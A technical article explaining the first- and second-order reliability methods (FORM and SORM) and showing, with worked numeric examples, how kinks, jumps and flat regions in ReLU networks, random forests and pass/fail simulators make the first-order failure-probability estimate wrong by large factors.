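# Nonsmooth and discontinuous failure boundaries in learned systems: where first-order reliability methods break down and what can replace them

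## The first-order estimate and what it assumes

Structural reliability analysis estimates how likely a structure or machine is to fail when its loads, materials and dimensions are uncertain. According to *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (Sudret, 2012), the field emerged in the mid-1970s and now underlies design codes such as the Eurocodes. Counting failures in random trials is usually too slow, because the failures of interest are rare and the computer models that predict them can take hours per run. The standard shortcut is the first-order reliability method (FORM), which finds the most likely combination of inputs that causes failure and computes a failure probability from that one point.

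Researchers now apply the first-order reliability method (FORM) to learned systems, meaning models and controllers whose behaviour comes from fitting data. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, compared FORM with their own estimator on image classifiers. Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026), in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, ran it on fast substitutes for a slow model of a soil slope, where it agreed with two sampling methods down to probabilities of about 0.001. FORM can therefore work on learned models, but the neural network in the slope study was a smooth function of its inputs, and many learned systems are not. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) warns that first- and second-order methods become less effective when the failure boundary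 is irregular.

### The failure probability

Write x for the uncertain inputs and f(x) for their joint probability density. A limit state function g takes x and returns a number that is zero or negative when the system fails and positive when it does not. For a car approaching a pedestrian, g might be the smallest distance between the two during the encounter, minus half a metre. The failure set consists of all inputs at which the system fails, and the failure surface is the boundary between that set and the safe inputs. The failure probability is the density added up over the failure set:

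P = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

An image classifier fits the same mould. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, add random noise to an image and ask how often the network's label changes. The network gives every class a raw score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The natural g is therefore the logit of the original label minus the highest logit among its rivals. (Tit and colleagues use the opposite sign, so in their formulas failure is positive.)

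The failure probability integral depends on the limit state function g only through its sign. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) shows three quite different limit state functions that have the same failure set and therefore the same failure probability. FORM, however, uses the values and slopes of g to search for the design point, so it can work with one g and break down with another even when both have the same failure probability.

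The obvious alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model on N randomly drawn inputs and estimates the failure probability P as the fraction that fail. The relative error of this estimate is about 1/√(NP). Sudret's rule of thumb, which follows from this, is that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs, or a hundred million runs for a probability of one in a million.

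### Standard normal space and the design point

Inputs come in many units and distributions, and it is hard to say which of two failures is "nearer" when one involves wind speed and the other steel strength. Engineers therefore transform the inputs into independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Such a transformation exists under mild conditions, as Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2021), in *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, explain; the usual ones carry the names of Nataf and Rosenblatt. The transformed inputs u live in standard normal space, where the density is

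φ(u) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−|u|²/2)

for n inputs. It depends only on the distance |u| from the origin, and one unit of distance is one standard deviation in any direction. From here on g(u) means the value of g at the original inputs that correspond to u.

The design point u⋆ is the failure point nearest the origin. Its distance from the origin is the reliability index, β = |u⋆|, assuming the origin itself is safe. Because the density falls with distance, u⋆ is also the failure point of highest density. The nearest failure point matters more than the others because this fall is steep. A point at distance 4 has about one thirty-third of the density of a point at distance 3.

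The same point has several names, including most probable point, most likely failure point and beta point. In large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how rare events happen, it is called the instanton. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) shows that for normally distributed inputs, the theory's leading formula coincides with FORM.

### Why a half-space gives exactly Φ(−β)

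Suppose g is linear, for instance g(u) = 15 − 3u₁ − 4u₂. The system fails wherever 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≥ 15, so the failure set is a half-space and the failure surface is the straight line that bounds it. The point on this line nearest the origin is u⋆ = (1.8, 2.4), at distance β = 3.

Rotating the axes so that one of them runs from the origin through u⋆ leaves the density unchanged, because rotation preserves distance from the origin. Let z be the coordinate along that axis, which is a standard normal variable. Failure happens when z ≥ 3, whatever the value of the other coordinate. The failure probability is therefore Φ(−3) ≈ 0.00135, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The same argument works for any number of inputs, so a flat failure surface at distance 3 gives exactly the same probability with two thousand inputs as with two.

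For any other failure surface, the first-order estimate is

P ≈ Φ(−β).

FORM puts a flat surface through the design point, perpendicular to the line from the origin, and computes the probability beyond it, Φ(−β). If the failure set is convex, it lies entirely beyond that surface, so Φ(−β) is an upper bound on the failure probability, a fact that Wagner and colleagues use. Without convexity, the estimate can err in either direction, sometimes by a large factor. The calculation does not show when this happens, and Der Kiureghian (2024) states in *Time-Variant Reliability Analysis by FORM and SORM* that no measure of the error inherent in FORM is available.

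### The correction for curvature

Breitung's second-order estimate, or SORM, multiplies the first-order one by a factor for the bending of the surface at the design point:

P ≈ Φ(−β) × ∏ 1/√(1 − βκᵢ).

The product runs over the n − 1 principal curvatures κᵢ, which measure how sharply the surface bends in each of the perpendicular directions along it. Here κ is positive where the surface bends towards the origin, but the sign convention varies. *Adaptive Importance Sampling based Neural Network framework for Reliability and Sensitivity Prediction* (2020) uses the opposite sign and so writes the product with 1 + βκ. Mixing the two conventions makes the correction go in the wrong direction.

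A short calculation gives the factor. At a distance t from the design point along the flat surface, a true surface with curvature κ is closer to the origin than the flat one by about κt²/2, which raises the tail probability there by a factor of about exp(βκt²/2). Since t is a standard normal variable, averaging this factor over t gives the correction, 1/√(1 − βκ), which is 1.20 for β = 3 and κ = 0.1. The average is finite only while βκ is below 1. At βκ = 1 the surface has the same curvature as the sphere around the origin that passes through the design point, so neighbouring points are about as close to the origin as the design point, and the formula divides by zero.

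Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, works through an example with a known failure probability, g(u) = β²/2 − u₁u₂. It has two design points at distance β, on opposite sides of the origin. At each point the surface bends away from the origin with curvature κ = −1/β, so the second-order estimate is Φ(−β)/√2 for each point and √2 Φ(−β) in total. For β = 3 the total is 0.0019, and the exact value is 0.0020. An analyst who found only one design point would report half the second-order estimate.

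The formula is asymptotic, becoming exact as β grows, and practitioners often adjust it at moderate β. Bourinet's *Strengths and limits of reliability assessment methods* gives a variant by Hohenbichler and Rackwitz that replaces β inside the product with φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ here is the density of a single normal variable. At β = 3, that ratio is 3.28.

### Finding the design point

The usual search is the Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler iteration, HL-RF for short. From the current point uₖ it computes the next one as

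uₖ₊₁ = [∇g(uₖ)·uₖ − g(uₖ)] ∇g(uₖ) / |∇g(uₖ)|²,

where ∇g is the gradient, the vector of slopes of g with respect to each input. In words: replace g by its linear approximation at uₖ, set that approximation to zero, and jump to the nearest point of the resulting flat surface.

Suppose g(u) = 15 − 3u₁ − 4u₂ again, and the search starts at (1, 1). At that point g = 8, the gradient is (−3, −4), and its dot product with the current point is −7. The bracket is −7 − 8 = −15 and the squared length of the gradient is 25, so the next point is −15/25 × (−3, −4) = (1.8, 2.4). Because g is linear, this is already the design point, and a second step would stay there. When g is curved, the search repeats the step until the point stops moving.

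Most of the computation in FORM goes into gradients. With a black-box engineering model, the analyst estimates each derivative by nudging one input and rerunning the model, so Bourinet gives the number of runs as proportional to the number of inputs. That number hardly depends on how small the failure probability is, which is FORM's great advantage over simulation. Neural networks reduce the computation further, because back-propagation, which is also used to train them, computes all the derivatives in one pass. When Tit and colleagues compare the computation different methods need, they count a gradient as two model runs, however many inputs there are. The slope problem of Robjanghvad and Youwai has 200 standard normal inputs, so nudging them one at a time would take about 200 runs for every step of the search.

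### Sampling around the design point

A design point is also a good place to put random samples. The Alignment Research Center describes the general idea for learned models in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*: draw from a distribution that favours the inputs most likely to produce the rare behaviour, instead of waiting for it to turn up. The analyst then reweights each sample by its likelihood ratio, the true density divided by the density that produced the sample. Design-point importance sampling draws v₁, …, v_N from a normal density q centred on u⋆, or from a mixture of such densities if there are several design points, and computes

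P ≈ (1/N) ∑ 1[g(vⱼ) ≤ 0] φ(vⱼ)/q(vⱼ).

The bracketed term is 1 when sample j fails and 0 otherwise. For a flat surface at β = 3, about half the samples fall in the failure set, and about 340 samples in total are enough to estimate the probability to within 10%, compared with about 74,000 for plain Monte Carlo. Because the sum uses the true failure set instead of a flat approximation, it can correct for the shape of the surface near u⋆, but it misses any failure region that no sample reaches.

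### The assumptions, and where each one enters

FORM needs four things to be true, and different steps of the calculation rely on them.

1. *g is differentiable near the failure surface, with a gradient that is not zero.* The HL-RF step uses the gradient and divides by its squared length, and the curvature correction needs second derivatives as well. This is a practical restriction even for ordinary structures. Der Kiureghian notes that his FORM analysis of vibrating structures does not work with a material model whose stiffness switches abruptly at the yield point; the analyst has to smooth the model first.

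2. *g falls towards the failure surface, so that the slope leads the search there.* HL-RF sees g only at the points it visits. Take a single input that fails when u ≥ 3. With g(u) = 3 − u the search arrives in one step. With g(u) = 1 below 3 and −1 from 3 upwards, the failure set and the probability are the same, but the gradient at the starting point is zero and the formula has no value. Gerasimov and Vořechovský point out that the assumption reaches well beyond FORM: subset simulation, which estimates a small probability as a product of larger conditional ones by lowering a threshold on g in steps, depends on it too. Nor does a gradient guarantee success. Bourinet reports an eight-variable test problem with a single design point that FORM has great trouble finding.

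3. *There is one nearest point, and no other part of the failure surface is almost as near.* The search does not use this assumption. It enters afterwards, when the analyst replaces the whole failure set by one half-space. Sudret remarks that industrial problems seldom meet the condition.

4. *The surface is nearly flat over about one standard deviation around the design point.* The formula Φ(−β) relies on this. Along the surface the probability spreads out like a standard normal variable, so most of it sits within a distance of one or two, and what the surface does there decides the answer. Small departures count. At β = 3, a surface that has drawn back by 0.1 at some spot has about a quarter less probability behind it at that spot.

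The fourth condition becomes harder to meet as the number of inputs grows, because the surface can bend in more directions. Der Kiureghian also warns that the volume further out grows so fast that the neighbourhood of the design point may no longer dominate the probability. He adds that in many structural problems the surface is close to flat in most directions. Whether this holds for a learned model has to be checked case by case.

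### ReLU networks, and three kinds of irregularity

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually takes a weighted sum without applying the max. Training sets the weights and constants. A small example with one input and two units is y = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1).

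The output of such a network is continuous and piecewise linear. At any input, each unit is either on (passing its number through) or off (returning zero). As long as that pattern stays the same, every unit computes either a linear function or zero, and stacking linear functions gives a linear function. The pattern changes only where the sum entering some unit crosses zero. At the crossing the unit returns zero whether it is treated as on or off, so the network's output does not jump, but its slope may change abruptly. In the small example, the slope is 0 for x below 0, 1 for x between 0 and 1, and −1 for x above 1. A network with k units has at most 2ᵏ patterns. Far fewer occur in practice, but a network of useful size still has a great many.

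If g is the output of a ReLU network, its failure surface consists of flat pieces that meet at edges, where units switch on or off. This switching complicates the analysis, but some methods exploit it. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes verification methods that split a problem into cases according to whether a unit is on or off. Bai, Huang and colleagues use integer programming to find the important failure points of sets whose boundary is defined by a neural network or a random forest.

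Learned systems break the assumptions of FORM through three kinds of irregularity:

- A kink is a place where g is continuous but its gradient changes abruptly. The margin of an image classifier has one wherever the strongest rival class changes, say from "truck" to "bus", even if the network itself is smooth.
- A jump is a place where g itself changes abruptly. A driving controller brakes if it judges an obstacle to be closer than 20 metres and steers around it otherwise, and the smallest gap to the obstacle may differ by metres between readings of 19.99 and 20.01.
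- A flat region is one where g is constant and its gradient is zero. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs into boxes and returns one number per box, so small changes of the input usually leave the output exactly as it was.

One system can have all three. A simulator that outputs only "collision" or "no collision" gives a pass/fail response, with no margin showing how close a safe run came to a collision. Its g is flat on both sides of the failure surface and jumps at the surface, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists and HL-RF cannot take its first step.

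## How wrong the first-order estimate can be

An analyst who has found the true design point, at distance β, knows one thing for certain: no input closer to the origin than β causes failure. The failure set therefore lies outside a ball of radius β, and the failure probability is at most the probability that a random input falls outside that ball. The squared length of a standard normal vector with n components follows the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, written χ²ₙ, so

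0 ≤ P ≤ P(χ²ₙ ≥ β²).

The distance β alone gives no tighter bounds. The upper bound is the exact probability when every point outside the ball is a failure. The lower bound is zero because the failure set may be a tiny ball of radius r that touches the larger one at u⋆. As r shrinks, the probability of failure goes to zero while β stays the same. Tit and colleagues similarly point out that when an attack finds an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a network err, the attack does not show whether the example is an isolated point or part of a large set.

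The gap between the bounds widens quickly with the number of inputs. At β = 3, where FORM gives 0.00135, the upper bound is 0.011 with 2 inputs and 0.53 with 10. At β = 5 with 100 inputs, FORM gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper bound is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. This is because a standard normal vector typically has length √n, so with 100 inputs almost every sample lies about 10 from the origin, far outside the ball of radius 5. For the upper bound to fall to 0.001 with 100 inputs, the design point would have to be 12.2 from the origin.

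Images are a more extreme case. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider small colour pictures with 3,072 inputs. A typical noisy copy lies 55 standard deviations from the clean picture. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, its nearest error is 2.33 standard deviations from the clean picture, 24 times closer. For such a system, the distance-only upper bound is effectively 1.

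The two extreme failure sets above both have smooth surfaces, so smoothness alone does not narrow the range. It does let the analyst measure the curvature at u⋆, which identifies both extremes. On the large sphere, βκ = 1 and the second-order correction breaks down. On the tiny ball, κ = −1/r and the correction goes to zero as r does.

Knowing the overall shape of the failure set or the safe set can bound the failure probability P from one side. Φ(−β) is an upper bound if the failure set is convex, as before, and a lower bound if the safe set is convex. The lower bound holds because the whole safe set lies on the origin's side of the hyperplane through u⋆, so every point beyond the hyperplane fails. If r half-spaces, each at least β from the origin, cover the failure set, then P ≤ rΦ(−β).

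### Two failure sets at distance 3

The extremes may look contrived, but two very ordinary failure sets also produce large errors.

Suppose first that a system fails only when all n coordinates exceed 3/√n. This could describe n redundant sensors that must all misread at once. The failure set is a corner whose nearest point to the origin has every coordinate equal to 3/√n, so β = 3 for every n. The coordinates are independent, so the true failure probability is Φ(−3/√n)ⁿ. With 10 sensors, this probability is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, and the FORM estimate, Φ(−3), is about 62,000 times too high.

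Suppose the system fails when any coordinate exceeds 3 in absolute value, as when one bad reading out of n is enough to cause failure. The safe set is a cube, and β is again 3. The true probability is 1 − (1 − 2Φ(−3))ⁿ, which is 0.24 for n = 100, so the FORM estimate is too low by a factor of about 175.

| Inputs | All coordinates above 3/√n: true P | FORM too high by a factor of | Any coordinate beyond ±3: true P | FORM too low by a factor of | Upper bound from distance |
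|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 | 0.0054 | 4.0 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 230 | 0.013 | 9.9 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 62,000 | 0.027 | 20 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴² | 8 × 10³⁸ | 0.24 | 175 | 1.00 |

The two errors have different causes. In the first case there is a single design point, and FORM is wrong because the surface turns away from the flat approximation immediately, in every direction. In the second case the surface around the point (3, 0, …, 0) is flat out to a distance of 3, so its curvature is zero and SORM gives the same estimate as FORM. No test of the immediate neighbourhood could distinguish this failure set from the half-space u₁ ≥ 3. FORM's estimate is too low because it includes only one of the 2n such points. For n = 100, adding the first-order estimates for all 200 points gives 0.27, close to the true 0.24, but the analyst has to know that the other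 199 exist.

For a safety case, an estimate that is 175 times too low is more dangerous than one that is 62,000 times too high, because it may put an unsafe system on the road. The overestimate may lead to an expensive and unnecessary redesign.

### A distance that does bound the probability

A theorem about normal distributions is easy to mistake for a guarantee that Φ(−β) is an upper bound. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues apply to image classifiers, half-spaces are extreme: among all failure sets with the same small probability, a half-space is the one that random inputs are typically farthest from. Let m be the median distance from a random input to the nearest failure. If m is above zero, the inequality gives

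P ≤ Φ(−m).

This holds for any failure set, with any number of kinks and jumps. But m measures distance from random inputs and β measures it from the origin, and the two can differ greatly. In the cube example with 100 inputs, the largest absolute coordinate of a random input is typically about 2.7, so m is 0.3 although β is 3. The bound Φ(−0.3) is 0.38, which is correct and not far above the true failure probability of 0.24. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) gives a similar result for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where, among error sets of a given probability, a cap cut off by a half-space has the greatest average distance from an input to the nearest error.

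Estimating m takes much more computation than finding one design point. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each picture and ran a 200-step search from every copy. The estimate also depends on each search finding the nearest failure. If a search stops at a farther one, m comes out too large and the supposed upper bound too small.

### Rarer failures do not cure the error

Der Kiureghian says that FORM tends to be more accurate for small probabilities and is asymptotically exact as β goes to infinity, which is true if the surface flattens fast enough as it recedes. If the surface instead keeps its shape and grows in proportion to β, FORM need not become exact, because the curvatures shrink as 1/β and every product βκᵢ stays constant. The ratio of the true probability to Φ(−β) then tends to the second-order factor, which need not be 1. FORM is therefore wrong by a fixed factor even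 though the surface is smooth (√2 in the earlier example with two design points), and SORM supplies that factor.

No fixed factor can correct the first-order estimate at a corner. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove this for normal inputs and failure sets with flat sides in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*.

Suppose that k facets (flat pieces of the failure surface) meet at u⋆, and let a₁, …, a_k be the unit vectors perpendicular to them, pointing into the failure set. Because u⋆ is the nearest failure point, it is a combination of these vectors,

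u⋆ = λ₁a₁ + … + λ_k a_k,

and in the case that matters here every λᵢ is positive. Now move from u⋆ by a small step v into the failure set. The density changes from φ(u⋆) to φ(u⋆) exp(−u⋆·v − |v|²/2). If tᵢ is the depth of the new point behind facet i, then u⋆·v = λ₁t₁ + … + λ_k t_k. The density therefore dies away within a depth of about 1/λᵢ behind each facet, and integrating over that depth contributes a factor 1/λᵢ. The remaining directions contribute only a constant, so

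P ≈ C exp(−β²/2) / (λ₁λ₂⋯λ_k).

If the whole failure set is scaled outward from the origin, every λᵢ grows like β and the probability behaves like exp(−β²/2)/βᵏ. FORM uses a single facet, so its estimate, Φ(−β) ≈ exp(−β²/2)/(β√(2π)), has only one power of β in the denominator. The ratio of the true probability to the FORM estimate therefore behaves like β¹⁻ᵏ, which goes to zero whenever more than one facet meets at u⋆. For the corner with two inputs, FORM is 4.7 times too high at β = 3 and 8.1 times too high at β = 6. For the corner with ten inputs, this factor eventually grows like β⁹. For the outside of a ball in n dimensions, FORM is too low by a factor that grows just as fast, like βⁿ⁻¹.

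Rounding off the corner does not make the second-order (SORM) correction accurate. With two inputs and a rounding radius r, the curvature is −1/r and the correction factor is 1/√(1 + β/r). At β = 3 this is about 0.18 for r = 0.1 and 0.06 for r = 0.01, although the true probability is nearly the same for both radii. The correct factor for the sharp corner is 0.21. On a ReLU network's surface, the curvature is zero on every facet and undefined at the edges, so SORM makes no correction on a facet and cannot be applied at an edge.

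The number of powers of β depends on what makes the failure rare. Bai and colleagues hold the network fixed and raise the threshold that its output must reach. The facets where the output equals the threshold then recede, but the boundaries between the network's linear pieces stay where they are, and the λᵢ that belong to them may stay constant. Only a λᵢ that grows adds a power of β. For example, suppose failure requires u₁ ≥ γ and u₂ ≥ 1, and γ grows. Two facets meet at the design point, but λ₂ is always 1, so the FORM estimate approaches about 3.8 times the true probability, and the ratio does not keep growing. Lowering the noise around a fixed classifier instead makes all the facets recede together, measured in standard deviations, and each facet with a positive λᵢ adds a power of β.

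### How close real classifiers come to a half-space

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space relation on trained image classifiers, using it in reverse to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise. If a fraction μ of noisy copies with noise level σ are misclassified, and the errors fill a half-space, the nearest error is at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and stays within a set distance of the picture. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger ones), the distance they found was close to the half-space prediction for most pictures.

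This is evidence for FORM on learned systems, but it is weaker for the probability than for the distance, because the first-order formula turns modest errors in distance into large ones in probability. When the true failure rate is 1%, the half-space prediction for the distance is 2.33 standard deviations. FORM would report 3.1% if the actual distance were 20% shorter than that, and 0.26% if it were 20% longer.

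For one ImageNet picture of a panda in the paper, the network classified 0.1% of copies with noise level 0.08 as a miniature poodle. If the error region were a half-space, the nearest such error would be at distance 0.246, but the search found one at 0.189, or 2.36 standard deviations. From that distance, FORM would estimate a poodle error rate of 0.9%, about nine times too high. The true nearest poodle error may be closer still, which would make the overestimate larger. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error on the same panda at distance 0.024.

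FORM errs the other way on the CIFAR-10 picture, where its estimate is too low. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.04 and the search found an error at a distance of 0.159, almost 4 standard deviations away, so FORM gives an error rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. The paper reports an observed error rate of 0.21% but a predicted distance of 0.081, which corresponds to a rate of 2.1%, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. FORM's estimate is about 60 times too low if the observed rate was 0.21% and about 600 times too low if it was 2.1%. Part of this gap may be because the search missed a nearer error.

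Training meant to increase the distance can also weaken its connection with the probability. Among the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the one that departed most from the half-space relation had undergone adversarial training, which uses attacked copies of the training pictures. Its errors were farther away than a half-space predicts, so FORM would understate their probability. Ford and colleagues also report that an adversarially trained network for MNIST handwritten digits became more robust to small deliberate changes without making fewer errors in noise. They attribute this to a failure of the half-space assumption. An analyst using β to judge that network would have wrongly reported that its reliability had improved.

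First-order estimates were accurate in the slope study by Robjanghvad and Youwai. Their three fast substitutes, of increasing flexibility, had reliability indices of 1.23, 1.24 and 1.13. These give first-order failure probabilities of 0.109, 0.107 and 0.130, all within the uncertainty range of the study's Monte Carlo result. With 200 inputs and distances this short, the upper bound based on distance alone is practically 1, so the agreement must come from a nearly flat failure surface. A failure probability above 10% is also an easy test. The comparisons by Ford and colleagues at 1% are only a little harder, and neither study shows how accurate first-order estimates are at one in a million.

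### Error bounds that have been proved

Wagner and colleagues prove bounds on the error from replacing an exact model with an approximate one. The first-order estimate is central to these bounds, but they do not guarantee that FORM itself is accurate. The limit state function g depends on the solution of a differential equation, which a computer solves on a grid of spacing h. The approximate g differs from the exact one by at most a constant times hˢ, where s is the solver's order of accuracy.

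Their first result compares the first-order estimates from the exact and approximate models, and shows that the relative difference shrinks like hˢ. It does not need a convex failure set. The second concerns the true failure probabilities of the two models, P and P_h:

|P − P_h| ≤ C hˢ Φ(−β_h),

where β_h is the reliability index of the approximate model. This one requires both failure sets to be convex. Neither result says how far Φ(−β) is from P, so Der Kiureghian's statement that no measure of FORM's error is available still stands.

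The proof uses convexity in one step, to bound the probability of the thin strip between the exact and approximate failure surfaces. The error is at most this probability. For convex sets, a strip at distance β has about as much probability as a flat slab of the same thickness, but a strip along a surface that wraps around the origin can have far more. With 10 inputs, a thin spherical shell at distance 3 has about 130 times the probability of an equally thin flat slab at that distance, so moving the surface by 0.01 changes the failure probability by about 0.006 instead of 0.00004.

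The proofs also require the gradient of g to be nonzero at almost every point of the failure surface. An error e in g moves the surface by roughly e divided by the length of the gradient, so a small modelling error can move the surface a long way where g is shallow. In the linear case that Wagner and colleagues work out, the constant in the bound depends mainly on the slope of g and very little on how rare the failure is.

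Learned systems violate several of these conditions:

- *Convex failure sets.* Dominating points are a minimal set of locally nearest failure points whose half-spaces together cover the whole failure set. A convex failure set has exactly one. Bai and colleagues found 217 for a small neural network with 10 inputs and 53 for a random forest on the same task, so neither failure set was convex.
- *A gradient that does not vanish.* A random forest and a pass/fail response violate this everywhere. A ReLU network can satisfy it, because its kinks take up no area on the failure surface, but only if g is not constant on any linear piece next to that surface.
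- *A uniform limit on the error in g.* The approximate model must be close to the exact one at practically every input. Training usually controls the average error over a data set, and rare failures lie where there is least data.
- *A distribution of g without concentrated values.* The probability that g falls in a short interval must shrink in proportion to the interval's length. A random forest has finitely many output values, each with its own positive probability.

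One step of the proof by Wagner and colleagues also doesn't cover ReLU networks. To show that a small error in g displaces the surface only slightly, they use a differential equation whose coefficients are three times differentiable in the inputs. They note that the rest of the argument holds wherever the displacement can be bounded another way. A ReLU surrogate for a convex problem might therefore qualify if it had a provable uniform error bound and minimum slope.

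### What β still measures

Even where Φ(−β) is useless as a probability, the reliability index β of a true design point is still the radius within which nothing fails. It also still describes how fast the failure probability decays. In the corner formula, the powers of β become negligible next to exp(−β²/2) on a logarithmic scale as β grows. Bai and colleagues prove that for a piecewise-linear model with normal inputs, −log P divided by β²/2 tends to 1 as the threshold rises, as long as failure remains possible at every threshold. This condition excludes a random forest, whose output cannot exceed its largest stored value. Large deviations theory gives the same rate for a fixed failure set under shrinking noise, provided the set has some volume arbitrarily close to u⋆. In both settings β determines the leading exponent, so halving the noise doubles β and, in the limit, roughly quadruples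 the logarithm of the probability.

Convergence to the limit can be slow. For the ten-input corner at β = 3, −log P is 17.6 and β²/2 is 4.5, a ratio of 3.9. The ratio falls to 1.4 at β = 10, but FORM still gives 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ against a true probability of 8.6 × 10⁻³², about 90 million times too high. A system with a larger β is also not necessarily safer than another at the same noise level. If the failure region is a half-space at distance 5, the failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 13 times that of the ten-input corner at distance 3.

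Published accuracy figures call for similar caution because they often refer to β rather than the failure probability. *A Synthetic Reliability-Aware PINN Benchmark for Offshore Wind Turbine Support-Structure Monitoring* (2026) reports FORM errors of 1% to 6% in the reliability index for a set of validation cases. At β = 3, a 6% error in the index changes the probability by a factor of about 1.8. In one further case, the gradient-based solver's search failed and returned β = 0, which no bound in terms of β can correct.

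Defenders of first-order methods value the design point for more than the probability estimate. Der Kiureghian says it adds to a simulation result the most likely combination of inputs at failure, the relative importance of each input, and the sensitivity of the answer to the assumptions. In *Failure Probability Estimation, a Short History*, Breitung accepts that FORM and SORM become increasingly inefficient as the number of inputs grows, but argues that the newer sampling methods also end up sampling near the design points. He recommends finding those points first and then sampling around them. For the cube with 100 inputs, this would mean finding all 200 design points.

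## Kinks: ReLU networks and other piecewise-linear models

The cube with 100 inputs has a failure surface of 200 flat faces. The failure surface of a trained ReLU network is also made of flat faces, but there are far more of them, they vary in size, and they meet at irregular angles.

Controllers are another source of such surfaces. Model predictive control chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over the next few time steps. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the resulting control rule is piecewise linear (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021, *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*). Its number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables and constraints, so engineers train ReLU networks, which take little computation to evaluate, to imitate the rule.

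If a piecewise-linear control rule with r regions steers a linear system for T steps, the final state is a piecewise-linear function of the starting state with up to rᵀ pieces. Fabiani and Goulart use mixed-integer optimisation to compute the largest gap between the network's action and the original rule's. This gap is a starting point for the uniform error bound that Wagner and colleagues' proofs require.

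### Where the nearest point lies

On one linear piece, g(u) = b − a·u with constant a and b, and the facet lies in the hyperplane a·u = b. The point on this hyperplane nearest the origin is ba/|a|². If that point is on the facet, it is a local nearest failure point, and the gradient there is parallel to the line from the origin. Otherwise, the facet's nearest point lies on its rim, where it meets another facet.

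The design point can lie on an edge only if the failure set sticks out towards the origin there. Where the surface folds the other way, moving away from the edge along at least one of the two facets leads closer to the origin, so the nearest point cannot be on the edge.

The gradient at the design point gives a and b for a single facet, but the probability spreads sideways over about one standard deviation. With two inputs there is one sideways direction, and a facet covers 4% of the spread if it reaches 0.05 standard deviations to either side of the design point, or 68% if it reaches a full standard deviation. With eleven inputs there are ten sideways directions, and a facet that reaches one standard deviation either way in each of them covers about 2%. The rest of the probability depends on other facets, which the gradient at the design point does not describe.

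### Why the second-order correction disappears

SORM takes its curvatures from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at the design point. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) notes that this makes SORM more computationally demanding than FORM. On a linear piece the Hessian is zero, so under normal noise SORM returns the FORM value. Automatic differentiation software typically returns this zero matrix without a warning.

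The ordinary Hessian does not exist at a kink, so *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a generalised Hessian that has meaning only inside an integral. For max(0, x), the generalised second derivative is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it is an infinitely narrow spike of area 1. All the curvature of a ReLU network is in such spikes, which an average over a region includes but a formula evaluated at one point almost always misses. Large deviations theory does not avoid this problem, because the second-order formula in *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* uses the same curvatures at the same point.

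The correction is nonzero when the noise is not normal. In their test on handwritten digits, Tit and colleagues add uniform noise between −ε and ε to each of the 784 pixels. They generate it from a standard normal u as ε(2Φ(u) − 1), a transformation that bends flat facets into curved ones.

The effect can be very large. For a linear classifier that gives all 784 pixels equal weight and has its design point at β = 5, FORM gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, but the true value is 2.7 × 10⁻¹², about 100,000 times smaller. FORM is wrong because it uses the slope of the transformation near zero, which treats the noise as 38% larger than it is. Each of the 783 curvatures is only −0.006, but their combined correction factor is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so SORM gives 1.3 × 10⁻¹², about half the true value. This classifier has no kinks, whereas for a ReLU network under the same noise, SORM would correct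 for the transformation but not for the kinks.

### A curve made of straight pieces

Suppose a system with two normal inputs fails when u₁ ≥ 3 − 0.1u₂². The design point is (3, 0) and the curvature there is κ = 0.2, so βκ = 0.6. The second-order estimate of the failure probability is therefore 0.00135/√0.4 = 0.00213. Integrating Φ(−3 + 0.1u₂²) over the normal density of u₂ gives the exact probability, which is also 0.00213.

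The curve can be approximated by straight pieces, each 0.1 wide, with their ends on the curve and one piece centred on u₂ = 0. A ReLU network can represent this approximation exactly over any finite range. The approximation moves the surface by at most 0.00025 and changes the failure probability by less than 0.1%. But the design point now lies inside a flat piece, where the curvature is zero, so SORM gives the FORM estimate of 0.00135.

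Using narrower pieces does not fix the second-order estimate. As their width shrinks, the surface converges to the curve and the exact probability converges to the curve's probability, but the estimate stays at 0.00135.

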